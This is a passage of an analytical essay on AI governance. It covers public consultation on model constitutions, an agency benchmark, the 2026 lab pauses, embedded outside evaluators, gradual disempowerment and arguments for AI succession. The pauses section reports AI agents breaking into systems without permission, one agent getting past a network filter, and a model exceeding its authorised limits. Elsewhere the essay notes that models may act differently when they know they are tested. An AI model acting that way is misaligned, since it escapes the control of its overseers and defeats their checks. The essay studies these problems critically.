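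OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content is easy to defend. A participant who sees one persuasive letter to one voter may reasonably find it harmless. The danger comes from sending ten million different letters, and nothing in the exercise showed participants that. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged each case without weighing such trade-offs. It could have explained the risk to the same participants and asked again. If they had still wanted the change, continuing to refuse would have meant overruling an informed public, which is much harder to justify.

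### A machine that drafts the compromise

Neither consultation gave people much chance to discuss their disagreements. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an experimental system for groups that disagree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, presented it in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group in Britain wrote down an opinion on a public question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group saw the drafts with the highest predicted support, ranked them and wrote criticisms. The language model then revised the statement in response. Participants generally preferred the resulting statements to ones written by human mediators.

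A preference for the machine's wording does not show that the machine represented the group fairly. A fluent statement may win because it reads well. The drafter can also steer a group without writing anything false, because several different statements may be acceptable to everyone. For example, a group might be ready to accept either of these:

- An assistant should give both sides of a political question.
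- An assistant should give both sides of a political question and say which side has better evidence.

If the software offers only the first, the group may approve it unanimously and never learn that it would have accepted the second. The second would lead to quite different answers about vaccines or climate change.

Human mediators can steer a group in the same way, and they can get tired or dislike a participant. But a mediator usually works with one group at a time, whereas software used by thousands of groups would push them all towards the same side if it were slanted. Researchers could measure how well groups resist this with a form of the seeded-error test. They would secretly instruct the drafting model to favour one side, then count how often groups used the criticism stage to bring the statement back to what they had wanted.

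The Habermas Machine at least shows its drafts to the people it is meant to represent. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with its participants, and says its interpretation may not match what they meant. Fixing this would take little time. If 1,000 participants each spent ten minutes reading and voting on the final changes, the total would be 167 hours.

### Tracing a change, and refusing one

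Comparing the Public and Standard models gives unusually clear evidence that the public's input was not just theatre. The models differed only in their constitutions, so the differences in bias and in willingness to discuss facts came from replacing the company's principles with the public's.

Tracing a difference to one principle is much harder. Anthropic says that the disability principle reduced stereotype bias in Claude 3, but the published experiment changed the whole constitution at once. Anthropic also trained both research models on the same prompts, which it says was probably a mistake. Some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate such constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Anthropic could test the effect of the disability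 principle by training two models whose constitutions differ only in that sentence.

The public can compare the wording before and after OpenAI's change but cannot see whether the models behave differently. OpenAI could test this using the participants' responses, which it has released. It could run the political prompts through a model before and after the change and publish how often the model's answer moved towards the one people had ranked first.

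The public had no veto in either case. About half of the concepts in the public constitution had no counterpart in Anthropic's, and the company adopted one principle. The public had a large influence on a research model but very little on the product, since Claude 3's constitution would have been almost the same without the consultation. OpenAI gave reasons for its refusals, but participants had no way to appeal. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that have higher authority in the Spec, so people have the least say over the rules that override all others.

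Later projects have gathered more opinions without giving the public more authority. OpenAI has released CoVal, a dataset of criteria that participants wrote for judging responses, and says the criteria represent the participants' views, not its own. In another post, OpenAI says it is investing in this kind of work "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans about their attitudes to AI, about fifty times as many people as helped write the public constitution, and it plans to repeat the survey regularly. A larger sample measures opinion more precisely but does not oblige the company to act on the results.

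In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it expects to keep revising (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, and says that publishing it lets people tell intended from unintended behaviour and give useful feedback. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, objects that the constitution places Anthropic above everyone else who gives Claude instructions. The article adds that such a thorough document seems to settle questions that legislatures and the public should keep debating, such as whether AI should help choose bombing targets.

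The second objection seems too strong as an argument against detail, because a vague constitution would leave the company with just as much power and give critics less to object to. But the first objection is right about who decides, and feedback does not change that. A company could give a public panel a limited veto, for instance over changes to how its models handle political questions, and commit in advance to publishing every case where it overruled the panel. No laboratory has announced such an arrangement.

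A veto of this kind would not need a large panel, because a random sample of 1,000 people measures opinion to within about three percentage points whether a model has a million users or a billion. Getting the company to accept the result would be harder.

### Whether an assistant leaves decisions to its user

Public rules set defaults for everyone, but individual users also need control over what an assistant does for them. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well 20 language models support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through their actions. The benchmark has six parts, each with 500 simulated user requests.

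| Part | What a model should do to score well | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Ask for crucial information that the request leaves out | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accept a user's unusual values without steering them towards conventional ones | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Point out a false claim that the user did not ask about | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 38.7% |
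| Encourage Learning | Guide a student without giving away the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 37.2% |

Language models largely built and scored the test. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 3,000 candidate requests for each part and rated their quality, and software picked 500 varied ones from the best 2,000. Another OpenAI model, o3, then scored every response by starting at ten points and subtracting for listed faults. In one case, a student asked for help understanding a statistical result but didn't want it explained directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions, suggested an experiment and scored ten, while Claude 3 Haiku just explained the answer and scored zero.

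o3 was also one of the 20 models tested, so it was scoring its own responses too. The researchers repeated the scoring with three other models and found fairly high agreement, between 0.72 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They also asked 468 people to score 900 of the responses. o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while an individual person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. o3 was therefore a reasonable stand-in for average opinion, but people disagree a good deal about which responses support a user's agency.

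Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest at avoiding value manipulation, with 23.3% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. In the value manipulation tests, a user might care more about palindromic numbers than about money and ask for help choosing between them. The assistant supports the user's agency by going along with the strange preference. In three other parts of the evaluation, it has to resist the user. Each request in the decision test includes reasons why the assistant should decide, such as the user's stress, and the model loses points if it does. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7% on this test and OpenAI's 21.2%. One possible explanation for Anthropic's mixed results is that a model trained to push back does so both when a user is about to hand over a decision and when the user merely has odd tastes.

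Sturgeon and colleagues see a tension between supporting agency and training models to follow instructions. This tension explains the decision test results well. In the learning test, however, students explicitly asked not to be given the answer and the typical model gave it anyway, so a model that followed instructions more faithfully would have scored higher. The researchers suggest that training which rewards correct answers may be the cause.

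Some of the scoring is also open to dispute. An adult who has thought about a job offer for weeks and asks an assistant to break the tie may be using their agency by asking. The researchers accept that some users will reasonably prefer a lower-scoring model, such as one that makes a sensible assumption instead of asking a question. A company could consult the public on defaults like these, since people's preferences differ and the right answer does not depend on technical knowledge.

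The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants. The finding that a model's habit of asking clarifying questions can be fragile may stay relevant for longer. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that consistently asked them, scoring 66.9%, while 12 of the 20 models scored under 10%. But its score fell with almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Companies that build products on a model routinely add such instructions, so their customers may never see it ask questions as consistently.

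## Pauses and outside evaluators at AI laboratories in 2026

The people who advised Anthropic and OpenAI on their models' rules had no say in how fast the companies built the next model. In 2026 that speed became a central point of dispute about human control of AI. Both companies paused some of their work after AI agents broke into computer systems without permission, and both later let outside researchers examine their safety work. According to the operational continuity argument, such pauses are usually a mistake, and good automatic checks would make most of them unnecessary.

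### The case for running without stops

In the strongest version of the argument against pausing for human review, each pause delays the work and everything that depends on it. Review also lets errors through unpredictably, because the same reviewer may catch a fault in the morning and miss it in the afternoon. Once someone has approved the work, everyone else has less reason to look at it, so the pause can make people feel safer than they are. On this view, automatic checks should run constantly, while people judge the results and improve the checks.

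Anthropic makes this argument's points about delay and error for coding agents, where its classifier stopped far more planted dangerous commands than human testers did. It also sells those agents, which are worth more to customers if they can run longer without waiting. The point about false reassurance comes mainly from critics such as Green, who would rather question the software than let it run unattended. AI companies now apply similar reasoning to their own research. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they present outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down.

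A defender could add that software's mistakes are easier to learn from than those of a tired human reviewer, whose decisions nobody can replay. Engineers can replay a wrong decision by an automatic monitor, find the cause and correct it for every agent at once.

But constant checking helps only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, showing that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass the same automatic test every hour for a year, and people who relied on those results would misjudge it each time.

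### Work that seldom waits

Anthropic comes closest to the arrangement recommended in the argument. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own measure and had its own models make the ratings.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since published an outside estimate of how this affects the pace of research. Its researchers examined internal data from Anthropic between mid-August and late October and interviewed employees. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The models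 appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The METR researchers disagreed about some of these conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also noted METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

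The working time lost to a pause depends on how many agents it stops. According to Anthropic's totals for August, the automatic monitor on its main internal platform, where about 30,000 agents run at once, blocked roughly 29 actions an hour. If a person needed five minutes to deal with each block and only the blocked agent waited, two or three agents would be idle at any time. If each block instead halted the whole platform while one person dealt with it, every hour of work would lead to almost two and a half hours of waiting, so all the agents would be idle about 70% of the time.

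The argument from delay is therefore much weaker against halting one agent than against halting everything, where it is very strong. But if training has taught every agent the same bad habit, or if the monitor itself has failed, stopping one agent won't fix the problem, and the company has to stop much more.

### The stops of August and September

The laboratories made several such wide stops within two months:

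- On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.
- On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
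- On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, the Press Trust of India reported. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked this wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.
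- On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

The companies made each of these decisions themselves. Their managers clearly had causal power, so this was not theatre. But the companies acted after their systems had misbehaved, and they had a commercial interest in starting again. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, which left that judgement to OpenAI.

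The pauses probably caused little delay. If OpenAI's research was speeding up as much as METR thinks Anthropic's was, a year's work would produce as much progress as 104 weeks at the previous year's pace. A complete two-week stop would reduce that to 100 weeks, and the company would have to stop for half the year to return to the old pace. The actual pauses covered only part of the work, so they delayed it less than a complete stop would have. They were too short to slow the field much, but they gave engineers time to repair safeguards.

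The financial cost is harder to estimate. A delayed model earns nothing, and customers may go to a competitor. Some pauses also carry a safety risk. Anthropic had reason to halt its external cybersecurity evaluations, because similar tests had led to some of the incidents, but nobody could use them to find new dangers during the halt. This is a better argument against pausing than lost revenue is, and it favours repairing an evaluation quickly over leaving it off.

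### Two promises of outside scrutiny

During these interruptions, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, every leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

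Amodei wants these embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess models during and after training. The idea comes from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they supervise. Without them, an agreement to slow down would depend on each company's word about what it was doing. Amodei also says that "pacing" does not mean halting training, which makes much of the proposal compatible with the continuity argument.

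The second promise came on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page agreement with four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

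Both promises have since led to agreements with evaluators. Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI introduced four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements' published terms differ from each other and from the Accord's requirements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | White House Accord |
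|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and staff for agreed questions | No minimum |
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto | Varies, with restrictions on some findings | No duty to publish |
| Power to halt work | None announced | None announced | A board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems |

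### What six people can see

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, desks in its offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The evaluators do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally intends to share architecture details, after internal approval, when the stakes are high enough.

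Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a scheme with three levels, and only METR has reached the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest. It does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading laboratory. He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have had decades to develop the process. Security companies sell audits, so they have an interest in calling for bigger ones, but the number of transcripts supports his point. If the six evaluators each spent 40 hours a week reading only the about 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's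 software flags weekly, they would have less than nine seconds for each transcript.

Outside evaluators can still learn a lot from a sample, as long as they choose it themselves. If they read 300 randomly drawn transcripts and find no serious problem, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the transcripts contain one. But 1% of 100,000 transcripts is 1,000. Krell's warning about "sampling error dressed up as assurance" applies most to rare and severe failures, which a sample of 300 would usually miss. To find such failures, evaluators need tips from employees and time to follow them up.

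### OpenAI's approved list

Outside evaluators find it much harder to talk to employees at OpenAI. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo Research has six people there for four months, and they may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

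Even what an approved employee tells Apollo may not reach the public. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, readers will learn only that OpenAI refused a confirmation and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. A long list of refusals would still be informative, but this rule gives OpenAI a good deal of control over the evidence.

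The other projects are also narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Amodei had put this check first among an embedded evaluator's duties.

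Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They are not neutral, but they know how the company works, and they contributed to METR's investigation of one of the summer's incidents. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, approved employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors.

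### Who pays and who chooses

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control. They also say AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.

METR meets much of this standard. Donations fund it, and it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Accenture, a consulting company and Anthropic's other large partner, is a harder case. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. It may do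 excellent technical work, but its planned investment alongside Anthropic gives it a strong reason to stay on good terms with the laboratory.

Goodfire has shown some independence, since it reportedly turned down an offer when OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. But laboratories still choose their evaluators and can decline to renew their access, which gives an evaluator that wants to stay a reason to be tactful. A public body that assigned evaluators to companies, as bank regulators assign examiners, would remove that pressure. The Accord does not set up such a system. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor and no single method of testing.

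### Publishing without the power to stop

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so these terms are a concession by Anthropic.

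The November report on Anthropic's pace gives some idea of how redaction works in practice, although McCandlish says that project began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluations. METR was able to publish its conclusion that Anthropic's research was speeding up, which was awkward given Amodei's call to slow down. But McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, and it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets. The conclusion may also have appealed to investors, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

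The announced terms give METR no power to stop a training run or a release. If its team found a dangerous fault, it could warn Anthropic's managers and later the public, but the managers would decide whether work continued. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, says that METR had not meant to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

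The Accord has the opposite weakness. Its board committee sits inside the company and must make sure problems get fixed, so it is much closer to having the power to halt work. But the directors depend on what the internal team and the auditor tell them, and none of the four commitments requires a company to stop work while it fixes a fault, to fix it by a certain date or to tell the public. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the committee may have causal power, which METR lacks, but not much of METR's epistemic access.

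Anthropic has made the commitment and signed the Accord, so it could combine the two. METR could report directly to the board committee, and the company could announce in advance which findings would stop a training run until the committee allowed it to restart. A seeded-error test could then show whether this worked. A small team would secretly disable a safeguard on a harmless practice run, and the company would record whether the evaluators noticed, how long their warning took to reach the committee and whether anyone stopped the run.

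The weaker promise may also be replacing the stronger one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its new assessments to the Accord, and thezvi notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. If OpenAI can satisfy the Accord with short projects and approved interviews, it has less reason to offer the access that Altman promised. Courts may matter more than either promise, because a judge can demand documents that an embedded assessor can only request. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control".

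### The opponents of slowing

Trump wants American companies to build faster. The Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's message as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. The best argument for this position is that a country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival that cares less about safety. Amodei shares that fear, so he combines a slowdown with limits on China's access to advanced chips. He and Trump disagree about how much of the American lead is worth giving up for safety.

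Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry does not need to slow down together. According to another ETV Bharat report, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety concerns. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes him calling the Accord "a significant positive step". The pauses of August and September support his view, since they happened without any law or common agreement. But a company that pauses alone risks losing customers while others share the benefit of the extra safety, so companies left to themselves will probably pause less than they should. They will also find it easier to pause after an embarrassing incident than before one.

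Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but expects research to continue at the same speed. He suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help with the danger of customers misusing models, but it would have done little about the incidents behind the 2026 pauses, many of which happened during training or testing, before release.

Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, object that people will die because of delays. Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, makes that argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Amodei takes this concern seriously too. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would cure such a disease in 2031 and a slowdown moved the cure to 2032, people would die in between who could have been saved. Whether a slowdown would still be worthwhile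 depends on how much the extra time reduces the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believes today's models are good enough to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Other critics say Amodei's proposal is too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, and that even the best safety practices it wants others to copy are far from adequate. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its own pace, though its chief executive wants the industry to slow down, gives this some support.

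Amodei wants legislation that would bind everyone. Earlier in 2026 he had called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A regulator would need an agreed measure of speed to enforce such limits. The best outside estimate so far comes from a report that Anthropic heavily redacted.

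## Must humans stay in charge for civilisation to continue?

Limiting the speed of AI development would give people time to write rules, but would not ensure they could still enforce them decades later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Supporters of the succession argument also expect people to lose control, but think people should welcome their successors. The dispute is about both how institutions work and what makes a civilisation worth continuing.

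### Why institutions serve people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments, markets and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and boycotting, and because these institutions need people to function. The second pressure is less visible but may matter more. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a soldier or official can refuse an order. Customs need living people to pass them on, so those that ruined their communities tended to die out.

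AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. If AI could do nearly all human work better and more cheaply, most workers would have no other work to move to. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so people could mistake the early wage growth for evidence that there was no need to worry.

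Suppose a government collects €80 billion a year in taxes from workers and €20 billion from companies. A school programme that costs €5 billion and raises workers' earnings by 10% brings in another €8 billion, so it pays for itself. If AI companies instead pay €90 billion and workers €10 billion, the same programme brings in only €1 billion. Voters may still want good schools, but the finance ministry no longer has a financial reason to fund them.

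Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a new source of income. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and no country has yet managed entirely without its people's work.

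### How the drift spreads

Institutions can sometimes correct one another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry. But industries also influence governments. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have a similar reason to lobby for it, and more money to spend on lobbying.

A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If wages collapsed, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If the government also regulated culture to protect citizens from manipulation by AI, it would gain power over what they read and watch.

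In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but make a shrinking share of economic and political decisions. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy appears wealthy.

The argument identifies pressures but does not show how strong they would be or how hard people would resist them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The lack of a plan would be a good reason to look for one, but not evidence that the process will run to completion.

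### Monarchs who kept the ceremony

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who worked on the paper, compares humanity's possible future to the history of kings. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he asked how monarchs who began with absolute power became figureheads with little freedom to act.

The British monarchy lost its power over prime ministers slowly. William IV was the last monarch to dismiss one, in 1834, and people came to believe this had undermined the Crown (Hazell and Morris, 2019). In 1931 George V could still persuade Ramsay MacDonald to stay on and lead a coalition. Today the monarch has no real discretion in choosing the prime minister.

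Some monarchs who tried to block a law lost the power to do so, at least temporarily. According to Globeistan's *How powerful are the remaining royals?*, King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign an abortion bill in 1990. The authorities declared him unfit to rule, and he returned once the bill had passed. Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg lost his role in making laws in 2008 after refusing to sign a euthanasia bill. According to The Political Quarterly, governments support popular monarchies on condition that the monarch stays above politics.

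The comparison fails in an important way, because kings lost their power to other people. Ginsburg (2023) writes that the surviving monarchies mostly yielded to elected assemblies, which gave far more people a say. If AI systems took over from humans, the lost power would not pass to a larger group of people.

A royal family's comfort is also a poor guide to how eight billion people would live. A country can afford one popular family, and its government gains from keeping them. Duvenaud's other comparison is with the English aristocracy, who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. As he understands it, they became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

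A figurehead can also matter in an emergency. Ginsburg recalls that in 1981 King Juan Carlos of Spain went on television and ordered soldiers back to their barracks, which helped stop a coup. This worked because the soldiers could recognise the king's authority and choose to obey, which machines would do only if someone had built them to.

### Why official posts would not stop it

On this account, elections and parliaments could continue while AI systems took over the work behind them. A minister might ask an AI system which law to pass, have it draft the text, and then ask it what the existing law says. An oversight board could question the minister, but it might need another AI system to check the reasoning. Better access to that reasoning would help the board, as it does other overseers.

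Competition could lead even a well-informed official to approve a policy they oppose. Suppose a minister understands an AI-drafted trade policy, dislikes it and has the legal power to reject it. If every rival country has adopted the same policy and rejecting it would cut national exports by a tenth, the minister may sign anyway. If successive ministers all sign for that reason, removing the post would change almost nothing. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight and then abandon it under this kind of pressure, so that voters keep electing people who cannot deliver it.

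But governments could still choose to keep humans in control, even if it is expensive. They already accept the cost of environmental and labour laws, and they could accept this one if enough voters wanted it. Kulveit and colleagues' deeper worry is that voters' wishes would count for less once the state no longer needed their work or taxes.

### The case for successors

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined humanity's "artificial progeny" taking its place. He expected intelligent machines to maintain and improve themselves, so that human culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he wrote that humanity might then have produced "a worthy successor", or transformed itself into something new.

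Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a four-step argument for succession in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel:

- No government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

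Sutton (2026) concludes in *The future of AI* that AI or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He calls this a transition from replication to design. Parents can have intelligent children without understanding intelligence, but designers who understood it could improve it deliberately. He says people should embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

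These steps support a forecast, but they do not show that the result would be good, and Sutton accepts that it could be bad. The forecast is also open to doubt. Starting in 1987, countries agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government, although AI would be much more profitable to keep than those chemicals were. Whether intelligent machines seek power also depends on what they want. Moravec's 1994 essay describes superintelligent companies that enjoy obeying the law because people built them that way.

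Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more explicit about the standard a successor must meet. In *Joscha Bach*, he presents a podcast series about intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* reports that, at a symposium Faggella organised on this idea, the former member of Congress Brad Carson objected that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella's condition rules out handing the future to whatever machine happens to win. It also requires somebody to judge whether a machine is worthy, and before the handover only humans could make that judgement for humanity.

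### What would be worth carrying on

The succession argument assumes that value lies in what people pass on, such as intelligence or culture, and not in the people themselves. One can test this by imagining two futures with exactly the same machines, science and music. In one, humans also live happily on Earth, while in the other they have all died. If the only value lies in what the machines carry on, the two futures are equally good. Anyone who prefers the first must give some value to human lives apart from what they pass on.

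A commenter on *Alignment and succession* imagines a "forest successionist" who would replace real trees with improved plastic ones. Another commenter replies that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and that the supporter of succession should be asked to imagine a forest that really is better. The reply is fair, but it leaves open who decides what counts as better. A list of desirable properties may omit what people value most.

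*Why I am not a successionist* puts more weight on descent. It contrasts humans' evolution from chimpanzee-like ancestors with an imaginary case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The case is persuasive, but it combines two possible wrongs. The llamas are not descended from the chimpanzees, and they stop the chimpanzees from having children. If the chimpanzees could go on living and having children, the llamas' success might seem much less troubling.

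Sutton suggests that people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring. Patel answers that kinship alone would not justify handing AI the future, because the Nazis were human too and nobody should want to hand it to them. Patel would rather give AI good values, such as honesty and a refusal to pursue harmful goals, as parents try to do with their children.

### Whether machines could carry it

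Machines can already store human knowledge, but some of what people value may depend on experience. A concert, for example, loses much of its value if nobody enjoys it. In Faggella's *Martin Rees* episode, Rees, a cosmologist, argues that humanity should step aside if the machines are conscious. Consciousness matters, but it does not seem a sufficient reason to step aside, because people do not have to give up their homes or their governments whenever they meet another conscious being.

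Moravec thought that a robot which simulated its next action and changed its mind would have "a kind of consciousness". But navigation software also compares routes before choosing one, and few people would conclude that it feels anything. If machines turn out to have no experience, a civilisation could keep growing after everything that made it valuable to anyone was gone.

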